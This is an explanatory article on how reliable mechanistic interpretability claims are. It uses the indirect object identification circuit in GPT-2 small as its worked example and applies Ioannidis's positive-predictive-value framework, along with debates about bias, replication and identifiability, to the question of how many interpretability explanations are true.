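# How many mechanistic interpretability claims are true? Positive predictive value, false alarms and stricter tests

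## Mechanistic claims and what it means for one to be true

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to identify the parts inside a neural network and what each part does, in order to explain how the network produces its behaviour. People design the training procedure but don't write the computation it produces, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They have published explanations of how language models complete sentences, compare numbers, recall facts and refuse requests. It is hard to say what share of these explanations is true, because for most networks no correct description exists to compare them with.

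Such explanations consist of mechanistic claims, which are statements that a named internal part of a network, or a set of parts, carries out a stated step in producing a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work behind a claim into three stages, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. It adds that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken unvalidated descriptions for conclusions.

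### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. The numbers the network computes while processing a text are its activations. They change with every text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Finally, the network converts the last token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

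Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies information mainly from those with high weights. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

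Single neurons, the smallest units in a network, are often hard to interpret because many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one concept each. A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations accurately and for using few entries at a time, but this does not guarantee that an entry matches a concept the model uses.

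Probing starts with a concept, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researcher trains a small classifier to detect that concept in the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may never use it.

Researchers intervene on the network to find out what it actually uses. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its value from another input, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model completing "the capital of France is" while a researcher inserts activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact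 that the answer is a city.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Circuits are usually scored on faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described one of the most studied circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, while John is the subject. The team made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

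Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

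| Class of head | Number | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up the record and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
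| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers confidence |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying after an ablation of the Name Movers |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that alters only the route from one component to another. For every prompt, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that it had no right answer. They then inserted one head's activation from the second version into the direct route to the output and measured the change in logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop. The team called these heads Name Movers and next searched for heads that influenced them.

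A head's effect on the output does not show what the head does, so each class of heads needed its own tests. The Name Movers placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, the team passed names through each head's weights and measured how often the same name was among the top five predictions. The rate was above 95% for all three Name Movers and below 20% for an average head.

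To test the S-Inhibition heads, the team inserted activations from prompts with altered names. Reversing the information about where the first "John" stood moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Also reversing the information about which name was repeated moved it to −3.16, so the wrong name now had the higher logit, by almost as much as the right name had before. This is good evidence for the proposed role, since a head with some vaguer function would be unlikely to reverse the answer this way.

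Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole. They kept the 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's performance. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. Something outside the 26 heads could evidently also do the task, and the team reported this as a gap in their account.

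### Four strengths of claim

"GPT-2 small has an IOI circuit" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most modest claim is that **a part matters to the behaviour**. Path patching supports this claim for the Name Movers. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. A researcher who had relied on that ablation alone might have concluded that the Name Movers don't matter. Both results are correct, because the model normally uses these heads but can compensate when they are removed.

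A stronger claim is that **a set of parts suffices**. The 87% figure is qualified evidence for this, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task once they removed every MLP after the first layer. The figure also depends on how the analyst chooses to ablate. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, passes too. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, at least as close as the 26-head circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal evidence in interpretability, that such results support a claim to have found "a circuit" for the behaviour, but that claiming "the circuit" requires ruling out the alternatives.

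A still stronger claim is that **the parts carry out a stated algorithm**. Different algorithms can give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so a better test uses prompts on which the stated one should fail. If the model discards every repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should leave it with no name to output. Wang and colleagues tried this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on normal prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The error rate rose, as the algorithm predicts, but a model with no basis for choosing between the names would be wrong about half the time.

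Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the same weakness in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). On their version of these prompts, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, so the three steps are at best part of what the model does. The isolated circuit did better than the full model it was supposed to explain, with a logit difference of 2.72 against the model's 2.12. When the prompts mentioned Mary a third time, the logit difference was 3.17 against 1.23, which gives a faithfulness of about 2.6, where 1 is a perfect match.

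Nainani and colleagues traced the surplus to the ablation. It cut every path that the original prompts had not needed, so the second "John" was the only token that could reach the output through the heads that detect repetition. The circuit therefore always suppressed John, whatever else the sentence contained. In the full model, a key S-Inhibition head divided its attention between John and the repeated Mary. The circuit succeeded on these prompts because of how it was tested, but a researcher looking only at its accuracy would have counted that success as evidence for the explanation.

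The most ambitious claim is that **the same account holds on other inputs or in other models**. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on their new prompts, they recovered every head of the original circuit, and 92% of the connections in one case and 85% in the other. The heads carried over to new inputs much better than the algorithm did.

There is less evidence across models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Other researchers later described an IOI circuit of 14 heads in Pythia-160M. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked one of these, head 2.6, which had been labelled a "previous-token head". Over 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token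 in only 42% of cases. The label may be more accurate for some IOI prompts, but it describes the head poorly in general.

Published wording often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They treat these as potential gaps rather than errors, because researchers in the field use words like "encodes" partly out of habit.

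### What "true" can mean without an answer key

In the everyday sense, a mechanistic claim is true if the network computes its answer in the way described. We can check this for a few small networks because people set their weights by hand or compiled them from a known program. GPT-2 small learned its weights in training, so there is no known program to compare a claim with. The closest substitute is expert judgement, and head 2.6 shows the limits of that judgement.

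More data will not always show which explanation is right, because several can fit all of it. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims, that "validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score records what happened when researchers intervened. They need further assumptions to conclude that this mechanism and no other was responsible, including that the circuit contains every causal route and that patching does not switch on dormant ones. Both assumptions are questionable for the IOI circuit, because the worst-case removals suggest there are routes outside it, and ablation switches on the dormant Backup Name Movers.

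Joshi and colleagues compare rival explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet will separate them. Rival explanations may likewise look identical until someone thinks of the right experiment. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, since one can describe the same circuit at several levels of abstraction.

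A more workable question is whether a claim would survive stricter testing than it faced when it was published. Stricter testing can mean new prompts, another form of ablation, a comparison with a random network, or a search for a rival explanation that fits equally well. Researchers can run these tests without first agreeing on what a mechanism is. The substitute is imperfect, because two incompatible explanations might both survive every test anyone has devised, and a sound claim can fail a badly designed test. Any verdict is also provisional, since there is always a stricter test to run. Still, this approach gives usable answers for IOI. The claim that these heads matter has held up on new prompts, but the three-step algorithm, as first stated, has not.

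Before the IOI work, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures, and that researchers seldom said what result would count against their claims. One of their examples was saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of an input behind a network's decision. Earlier experiments had shown that many such maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. Leavitt and Morcos asked for specific hypotheses with a stated null outcome, meaning what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were wrong. Two years later, Wang and colleagues partly did this by measuring their circuit against numerical criteria, including the ones it failed.

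### From one claim to many

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of claims accepted as true that are true. Suppose ten teams each publish a circuit that passed the usual tests of the time, and six of the ten later pass a stricter test. The PPV of those published claims is 60%. A reader needs this figure to decide how far to trust a new paper that nobody has retested. PPV does not count explanations that failed the original tests and so were never published.

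The figure also depends on which claim one retests. In an invented example, retests of the same ten circuits might support "these heads matter" for nine, "these heads suffice" for six, "these heads carry out this algorithm" for three and "other models do the same" for one. The IOI circuit shows how such a spread can arise, because present evidence supports the first claim about it but not the third.

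## How prior odds, error rates and bias determine the share of true claims

Without known answers to check against, researchers can't count the true claims in a field, but they can estimate the share from how plausible the claims were before testing and how well the tests separate true claims from false ones. The method comes from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used it to argue that in most fields a published finding is more likely to be false than true. He assumed the input values rather than measuring them, and much of the later dispute has been about those values.

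Medical researchers usually test a claim by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they count a p-value below 0.05 as positive, or "statistically significant". A field that follows this convention strictly will accept about 5% of the false claims it tests. The share of accepted claims that are false is a different quantity, and it can be far larger than 5%.

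### Counting true and false positives

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. The prior odds R are 200/800, or 0.25. If the detection rate (1−β) is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate (α) is 0.05, the tests accept 160 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Rejected | 40 | 760 | 800 |
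| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 accepted claims, 160 are true, so the PPV is 0.80. One accepted claim in five is false, even though the test accepts only one false claim in twenty, because false claims outnumbered true ones four to one before testing.

The general formula follows in the same way. Out of c claims, cR/(R+1) are true and c/(R+1) are false. The tests accept (1−β)cR/(R+1) of the former and αc/(R+1) of the latter. Dividing the accepted true claims by all accepted claims cancels c/(R+1) and leaves

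PPV = (1−β)R / (R − βR + α)

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the calculation is simpler in odds:

posterior odds = R × (1−β)/α

In the example, 0.25 × 0.8/0.05 = 4, so the odds that an accepted claim is true are four to one, which is again a PPV of 0.80. The multiplier (1−β)/α, here 16, is the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a positive result supports a claim. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific reliability, points out that a positive result leaves a claim exactly as probable as before if the ratio is 1, and counts against the claim if the ratio is below 1. A test that accepts 95% of true claims is therefore useless if it also accepts 95% of false ones.

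Accepted claims are more often true than false when (1−β)R is greater than α. In the example, this requires a false-alarm rate below 0.20. Lower prior odds make the requirement much harder to meet. Ioannidis imagined a scan of 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, with about ten real links among them. At a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scan would find six of the real links along with about 5,000 spurious ones. A positive result would multiply the probability that a variant is linked to schizophrenia by 12, but only from 0.01% to 0.12%.

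A low PPV therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did poor work. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) makes this point in response to Ioannidis's more alarming tone. Exploratory research tests many hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, so most of its positive results will be false even if every study is sound. The remedy is to follow up with validation studies.

### Bias, competing teams and lax tests

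The figure of 0.80 assumes that researchers test each claim once, as planned, and report whatever they find. Ioannidis extended the formula to cover bias and competition between teams. The table applies both extensions to the same 1,000 claims and adds a test that lets through half of all false claims.

| Case | True claims accepted (of 200) | False claims accepted (of 800) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
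| Starting point | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Bias, u = 0.3 | 172 | 268 | 0.39 |
| Ten teams, any single positive counts | 200 | 321 | 0.38 |
| Lax test, α = 0.5, no bias | 160 | 400 | 0.29 |
| Lax test with bias, α = 0.5, u = 0.3 | 172 | 520 | 0.25 |

Bias (u) is the share of analyses that would not have given a positive result but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might leave out inconvenient patients, change the definition of the disease, or report only the subgroup in which a drug seemed to work. Ioannidis assumed that u is the same for true and false claims, since researchers rarely know which is which. With u = 0.3, bias rescues 12 of the 40 true claims that the tests missed. It also turns 228 of the 760 correctly rejected false claims into positives. The formula becomes

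PPV = ([1−β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

In the case of competing teams, n teams test every claim independently, and the claim counts as accepted once any of them gets a positive result. With ten teams, a true claim is almost certain to pass. A false claim now has a 40% chance, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. Leaving bias aside, the formula is

PPV = R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − [1−α]ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

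The same arithmetic applies to one team that tries ten independent analyses and reports the best. Analyses of the same data would not be fully independent, so the share of true claims would usually fall by less.

The lax test has a Bayes factor of only 1.6, so passing it raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 29%. Bias makes less difference here than it did to the strict test, because the lax test already passes half the false claims, so bias can add fewer false positives.

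### What the terms mean in interpretability

Ioannidis wrote about statistical significance, but most mechanistic claims carry no p-value. P-values have long been rare in machine learning generally. Card and Srivastava (2014), in *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"*, searched the papers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2000 to 2012 and found only about 100. Applying the formula to interpretability therefore requires translating its terms. The translation below is an interpretation that Ioannidis did not propose.

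| Term | Medicine | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| R | Ratio of real to absent effects among those tested | Ratio of true to false explanations among those tested |
| 1−β | Chance that a study detects a real effect | Chance that a true explanation passes the field's usual checks |
| α | Chance of a significant result when there is no effect | Chance that a false explanation passes the same checks |
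| u | Share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive | The same, through the choice of prompts, metric, ablation or threshold |
| n | Teams testing the same effect | Teams, or repeated attempts by one team, to explain the same behaviour |

The false-alarm rate, α, changes most between medical research and interpretability. Medical researchers choose it in advance, at least in principle, but in interpretability nobody chooses it, and it depends on checks whose error rates are mostly unknown. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that they offered scores such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation as evidence for causal claims, but none had a section stating the assumptions that would justify this. An audit of 30 papers by two human coders found the same tendency, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

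*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability paper on small transformers, argues that a sceptic reading a typical claim, such as "this head is an induction head", cannot tell whether the researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It proposes setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. This would limit the bias u, because researchers could no longer adjust the standard to suit the result, but the false-alarm rate α would still be unknown. If a circuit must reach 80% faithfulness, for example, α is known only after someone has measured how often false circuits reach 80%.

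The false-alarm rate, α, also depends on which false explanations researchers are likely to propose. A random handful of attention heads would fail most tests of the IOI circuit, but an explanation with the right heads and the wrong algorithm could pass many of them. A careful researcher's wrong guesses will tend to be hard to catch. The worked example uses an α of 0.5 only as an illustration.

Bias is also difficult to separate from α in this field. The definition of u refers to an analysis that "would not have" been positive, which assumes there was a planned analysis to compare with, and exploratory interpretability work often has none. Readers mostly need the combined effect of α and bias, which is the chance that a false claim is published as a positive result. In the worked example with bias, this is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.34. In 2005, Ioannidis expected bias to be worst where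 researchers are still experimenting with their methods of analysis and report only the "best" results, and he gave artificial intelligence methods as his example.

Ioannidis described a "null field", in which there are no true effects to discover, so any effects researchers report are a measure of their bias. Medical researchers can seldom be sure that they are working in a null field, but interpretability researchers can create one by applying their methods to a network with random weights. They can also estimate detection rates on networks whose mechanism they already know.

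Nobody appears to have estimated all the terms needed to calculate a PPV for mechanistic interpretability. The closest thing to a survey is Joshi and colleagues' review of how papers word their claims, but it did not test whether the claims were true.

A reliable figure for the false-alarm rate would be useful even without the other quantities. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) adapts Ioannidis's argument to scientific findings made with generative AI, and shows that when people misjudge the strength of a test, the resulting error in the odds does not depend on the prior odds or the detection rate. If interpretability researchers believe that their checks pass 5% of false explanations when the checks really pass 50%, they will overstate the odds that an accepted claim is true by a factor of ten. In the worked example, they would believe the odds were four to one when the true odds are two to five.

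### Goodman and Greenland's objections

In *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, but denied that Ioannidis had proved that most findings are false. In their view, he assumed that most tested hypotheses are false and then used a model in which no study could provide enough evidence to overcome that assumption.

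They objected in part that the model treats all significant results alike. For a hypothesis with a prior probability of 20% (R = 0.25), they calculated that a p-value of exactly 0.05 raises the probability to 40%, and one of 0.001 raises it to 96%. If one knows only that the p-value was 0.05 or less, the probability is 80% in both cases. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, where the evidence is modest.

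The same point applies to interpretability, where a circuit's score is more informative than the fact that it passed. But a higher score is stronger evidence only if false explanations rarely reach it. For example, the IOI circuit outscored the full model on Nainani and colleagues' new prompts, which counted against the explanation.

Goodman and Greenland objected more strongly to the bias term. Setting u at 0.3 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 34% and cuts the Bayes factor from 16 to 2.6. They noted that statisticians commonly regard a factor of 3 to 5 as weak evidence and one above 20 as strong. They also argued that the model uses u to represent practices that do very different amounts of harm as the same bias. In their example, researchers test a heart drug mainly to see whether it prevents deaths, and find no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a marked improvement in heart function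 (p = 0.001). Researchers who then emphasise heart function have abandoned their plan, but their claim may well be true, whereas researchers who alter the data to show fewer deaths have invented a finding.

An interpretability team can easily end up like the honest heart researchers, for instance by setting out to explain one behaviour and finding a head that matters for another. The claim about that head may still be true, but it should get the lower prior odds of something found by searching. Goodman and Greenland warned against counting this twice, once through low prior odds (R) and again through high bias (u).

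Ioannidis answered that bias is well documented and has to be reduced, not ignored. He also showed that it puts a ceiling on PPV. As both kinds of error shrink towards zero,

PPV(max) = 1 − u/(R + u)

With R = 0.25 and u = 0.3, at most about 45% of accepted claims would be true, even with a perfect test. To raise that share above one half, researchers would first have to bring u below R.

Most of the low PPVs in Ioannidis's 2005 paper do not depend on his disputed assumptions about bias. The paper gave a PPV below one half for seven of nine types of study. When Goodman and Greenland removed bias from the calculation, only two of the seven rose above one half: well-powered exploratory epidemiology, which went from 20% to 62%, and meta-analyses of small studies, which went from 41% to 84%. The other five stayed below one half because Ioannidis had given them low prior odds and low detection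 rates. He had not measured those values or the bias, so Goodman and Greenland were right that he had not proved the claim in his title.

Goodman and Greenland also rejected Ioannidis's claim that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams compete. If ten teams each test all 1,000 claims in the worked example, they will produce 1,600 true positives and 400 false ones. Goodman and Greenland were right that any given positive study still has an 80% chance of being correct. But those studies support 200 true claims and 321 false ones, because many true positives support the same claim while the false positives are spread over more claims. Ioannidis's formula gives the share of true claims among those with at least one positive result, although he had described it as the PPV of "isolated findings".

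Which count is relevant depends on what gets published. If all ten teams report, a reader can distinguish true claims from false ones fairly well, since a true claim will have about eight positive results and a false one usually none or one. If only the first positive result appears, the positive predictive value is 0.38. In his reply, Ioannidis drew much the same distinction between furtive competition and teams that share all their results.

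Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises PPV. In the worked example, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again, from 4 to 64, and raises the PPV to 98%. This calculation holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. A false explanation that passes because of a quirk of the ablation will probably pass again if another team ablates in the same way.

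### Estimating the share from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to measure what Ioannidis had assumed. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical and epidemiological journals between 2000 and 2010. When there is no real effect, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, whereas real effects produce p-values that cluster near zero. From the mix of these two patterns, they estimated that 14% of the reported findings were false.

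Critics questioned both the data and the method. Card and Srivastava, summarising the replies, mention a check in which a typical paper contained about 24 p-values but only two appeared in its abstract, often including the best one. About half the studies were randomised trials or systematic reviews, which are more reliable than most medical research. Jager and Leek had also left out a cluster of values at exactly 0.05, and including it would have raised the estimate to about 21%. When one group of critics applied the method to hypotheses they knew to be false, it greatly underestimated the number of false findings. Lydersen and Langaas (2021) report in *Different methods* that Jager and Leek conceded in their rejoinder that 14% was probably optimistic, but thought the true figure unlikely to exceed 50% for well-conducted studies.

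Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) repeated the exercise in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* to address several of these criticisms. They used only clinical trials, took one result per abstract, and estimated that the highest share of false findings consistent with the data was 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%).

These results conflict with Ioannidis's title more than with his calculations. He had predicted a PPV of 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial, and the implied 15% of false findings is very close to Schimmack and Bartoš's estimate. His low figures were for exploratory and underpowered studies, which are rare in a sample of clinical trials from top journals. Most mechanistic interpretability is exploratory, so the estimates for trials provide little reassurance about its claims. Nobody can repeat Schimmack and Bartoš's analysis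 for interpretability without a large collection of p-values.

### Claims that are partly right

The formula assumes that each claim is either true or false, but an explanation can be right in only some respects. Statisticians have raised the same objection about medicine, where effects vary in size and few are exactly zero. Leek (2013) acknowledged in *Is most science false?*, a blog post summing up the debate over his own paper, that the answer probably depends on how one defines "false".

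Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested how much this matters by simulating fields in which effects could take any size. They called a claim true if the effect exceeded the minimum that researchers would care about, which they set at half a standard deviation. They reran Ioannidis's scenarios with four distributions of effects. The PPV was 76% to 84% for good randomised trials, where Ioannidis had calculated 85%, and 17% to 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology, where he had calculated 20%. His conclusions were therefore not a result of simplifying effects to true and false.

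They also found that raising the detection rate could do harm. A very sensitive study picks up effects slightly below the minimum, which enter the literature as positive results. A similar problem arises in interpretability, where a researcher can run a model on as many prompts as needed. With 100,000 prompts, almost any component will show some reliable effect on the output, so the claim that a component "matters" is true but uninteresting unless the researcher states how large an effect counts.

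Setting a minimum works well for claims about size, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. It works less well for claims about algorithms, such as the three-step account of the IOI circuit, because an algorithm has no size to compare with the minimum. For these claims, one could decide in advance on what share of new prompts the algorithm must correctly predict the model's behaviour. Different cut-offs would give different PPVs, so a PPV for the field would mean little without its cut-off.

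### Replication rates in other sciences

Other sciences have tested samples of published claims by repeating the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the largest recent effort, covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts equally. In psychology and the other disciplines with more than 20 replications, the rate by paper was between 42.5% and 49%. Lydersen and Langaas describe an earlier project that repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

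Card and Srivastava describe a study in which Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited papers claiming that a medical treatment worked. Later, more rigorous research had tested 34 of these claims. It confirmed 20, found weaker effects for seven and contradicted seven. Early findings in genetics held up much less often. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Ioannidis's model would predict such a gap, since the prior odds that any one gene variant is linked to a given disease are very low.

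A replication rate differs from a PPV because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original study in a way that changes the result. The 2026 project had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original ones, but the median effect in the replications was less than half the original size, so some of the failures may be real effects that were too small to detect. The rate also depends on how success is defined. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria.

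Repeating an interpretability study in the same way would reveal even less. Psychologists who replicate a study recruit new participants, so chance patterns in the first sample usually disappear. Researchers who rerun the same code on the same network and prompts should get almost the same numbers, whether or not the explanation is right. A high replication rate from such reruns would show that the code works and that the authors reported its output accurately. A figure comparable to the 49% would require stricter tests that could expose a false explanation, for instance on newly trained copies of the network.

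## Prior odds: how many explanations compete for the same behaviour

The prior odds of a claim depend partly on how many other explanations compete with it. If ten explanations of a behaviour are equally plausible and exactly one is true, the prior odds R for each are 1 to 9. With a thousand explanations, R is 1 to 999. Passing a test with a Bayes factor of 16, like the strict test in the worked example, would then still leave the claim's probability below 2%.

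### Counting circuits

A very large number of possible circuits compete to explain the same behaviour. Researchers commonly draw GPT-2 small as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can take its output as input. Each head receives three edges from every node in earlier layers, one each for its query and key, which determine where it attends, and one for its value, which is what it copies. The graph has 32,491 edges. A circuit can include or omit each edge, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits.

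The count depends on how researchers draw the graph. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) drew it with only 11,467 edges in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mainly because they gave each head one input instead of three.

If one circuit were true and all the others were false and equally plausible, no realistic amount of testing would help. It would take more than 8,000 independent tests with a Bayes factor of 16 to bring the odds to even. But researchers know a good deal before they test anything:

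- **Architecture.** Only attention heads move information between positions, so any account of the IOI task must include heads that carry something about the names to the last word, where the model answers.
- **Earlier findings.** Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, seem to serve many tasks, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). An explanation that uses them starts with better odds than one that needs an unfamiliar kind of head.
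- **Simplicity.** GPT-2 small has 497,784 sets of one to three heads, and five tests of the same strength could bring one of them to better than even odds. The 26-head IOI circuit would not be on that list, however.

Most possible circuits would fail even a lax test, so the relevant count is the number of explanations that survive testing. A test that all of these explanations pass does not change their odds relative to one another.

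### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that survived testing in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers usually do.

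One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each circuit they kept, they listed every way to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

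The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers usually test a match with an interchange intervention, in which they patch the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons that predicted every output correctly, including some for each algorithm.

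As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

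These totals include explanations that many readers would consider the same. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found that four of them fitted, in 12 ways. The simplest formula computes "at least one input is on" and "not both are on", then requires both to be true. The second computes "neither is on" and "both are on", then requires both to be false. This is the same calculation in the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in a similar way, so counting each pair as one formula reduces the 12 matches to six.

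All 12 matches also give one neuron the same role, registering whether both inputs are on, but they differ in the roles they give the other neurons. The circuit-first search, which used a looser criterion, allowed 24 labellings of one circuit in the same network, and in half of them that neuron registers whether both inputs are off.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over from XOR networks to language models, which are far more complex. But they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger networks should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

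### When evidence can single out one answer

A question is identifiable if its evidence, in principle, singles out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper mainly about false alarms, gives a formal definition for interpretability. One first specifies three things: a probability distribution μ over the questions q that an explanation should answer, a set of explanations to consider, and a measure of error D. A question might be what the network outputs for some prompt, or what it would output after a given ablation. The expected error of an explanation e is

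L(e) = the average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the set has the lowest expected error L, ignoring differences agreed in advance to be trivial. More data does not make a task identifiable, because L is already an average over all the data one could collect.

A task may be unidentifiable because the questions constrain the explanation too little, which is called underspecification. For example, many different probes may predict a label from the activations equally well. The usual remedy is to consider fewer or simpler explanations. A task may also be unidentifiable because the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, which is called overdetermination. The remedy then is to ask about more interventions.

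The smallest example of overdetermination is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals the input, and either node alone would be enough to produce it. The table shows which circuits pass which tests.

| Circuit | Gives the right output with the rest ablated to 0 | Predicts what happens when A is forced to 1 | Predicts what happens when B is forced to 1 |
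|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | No | No |
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

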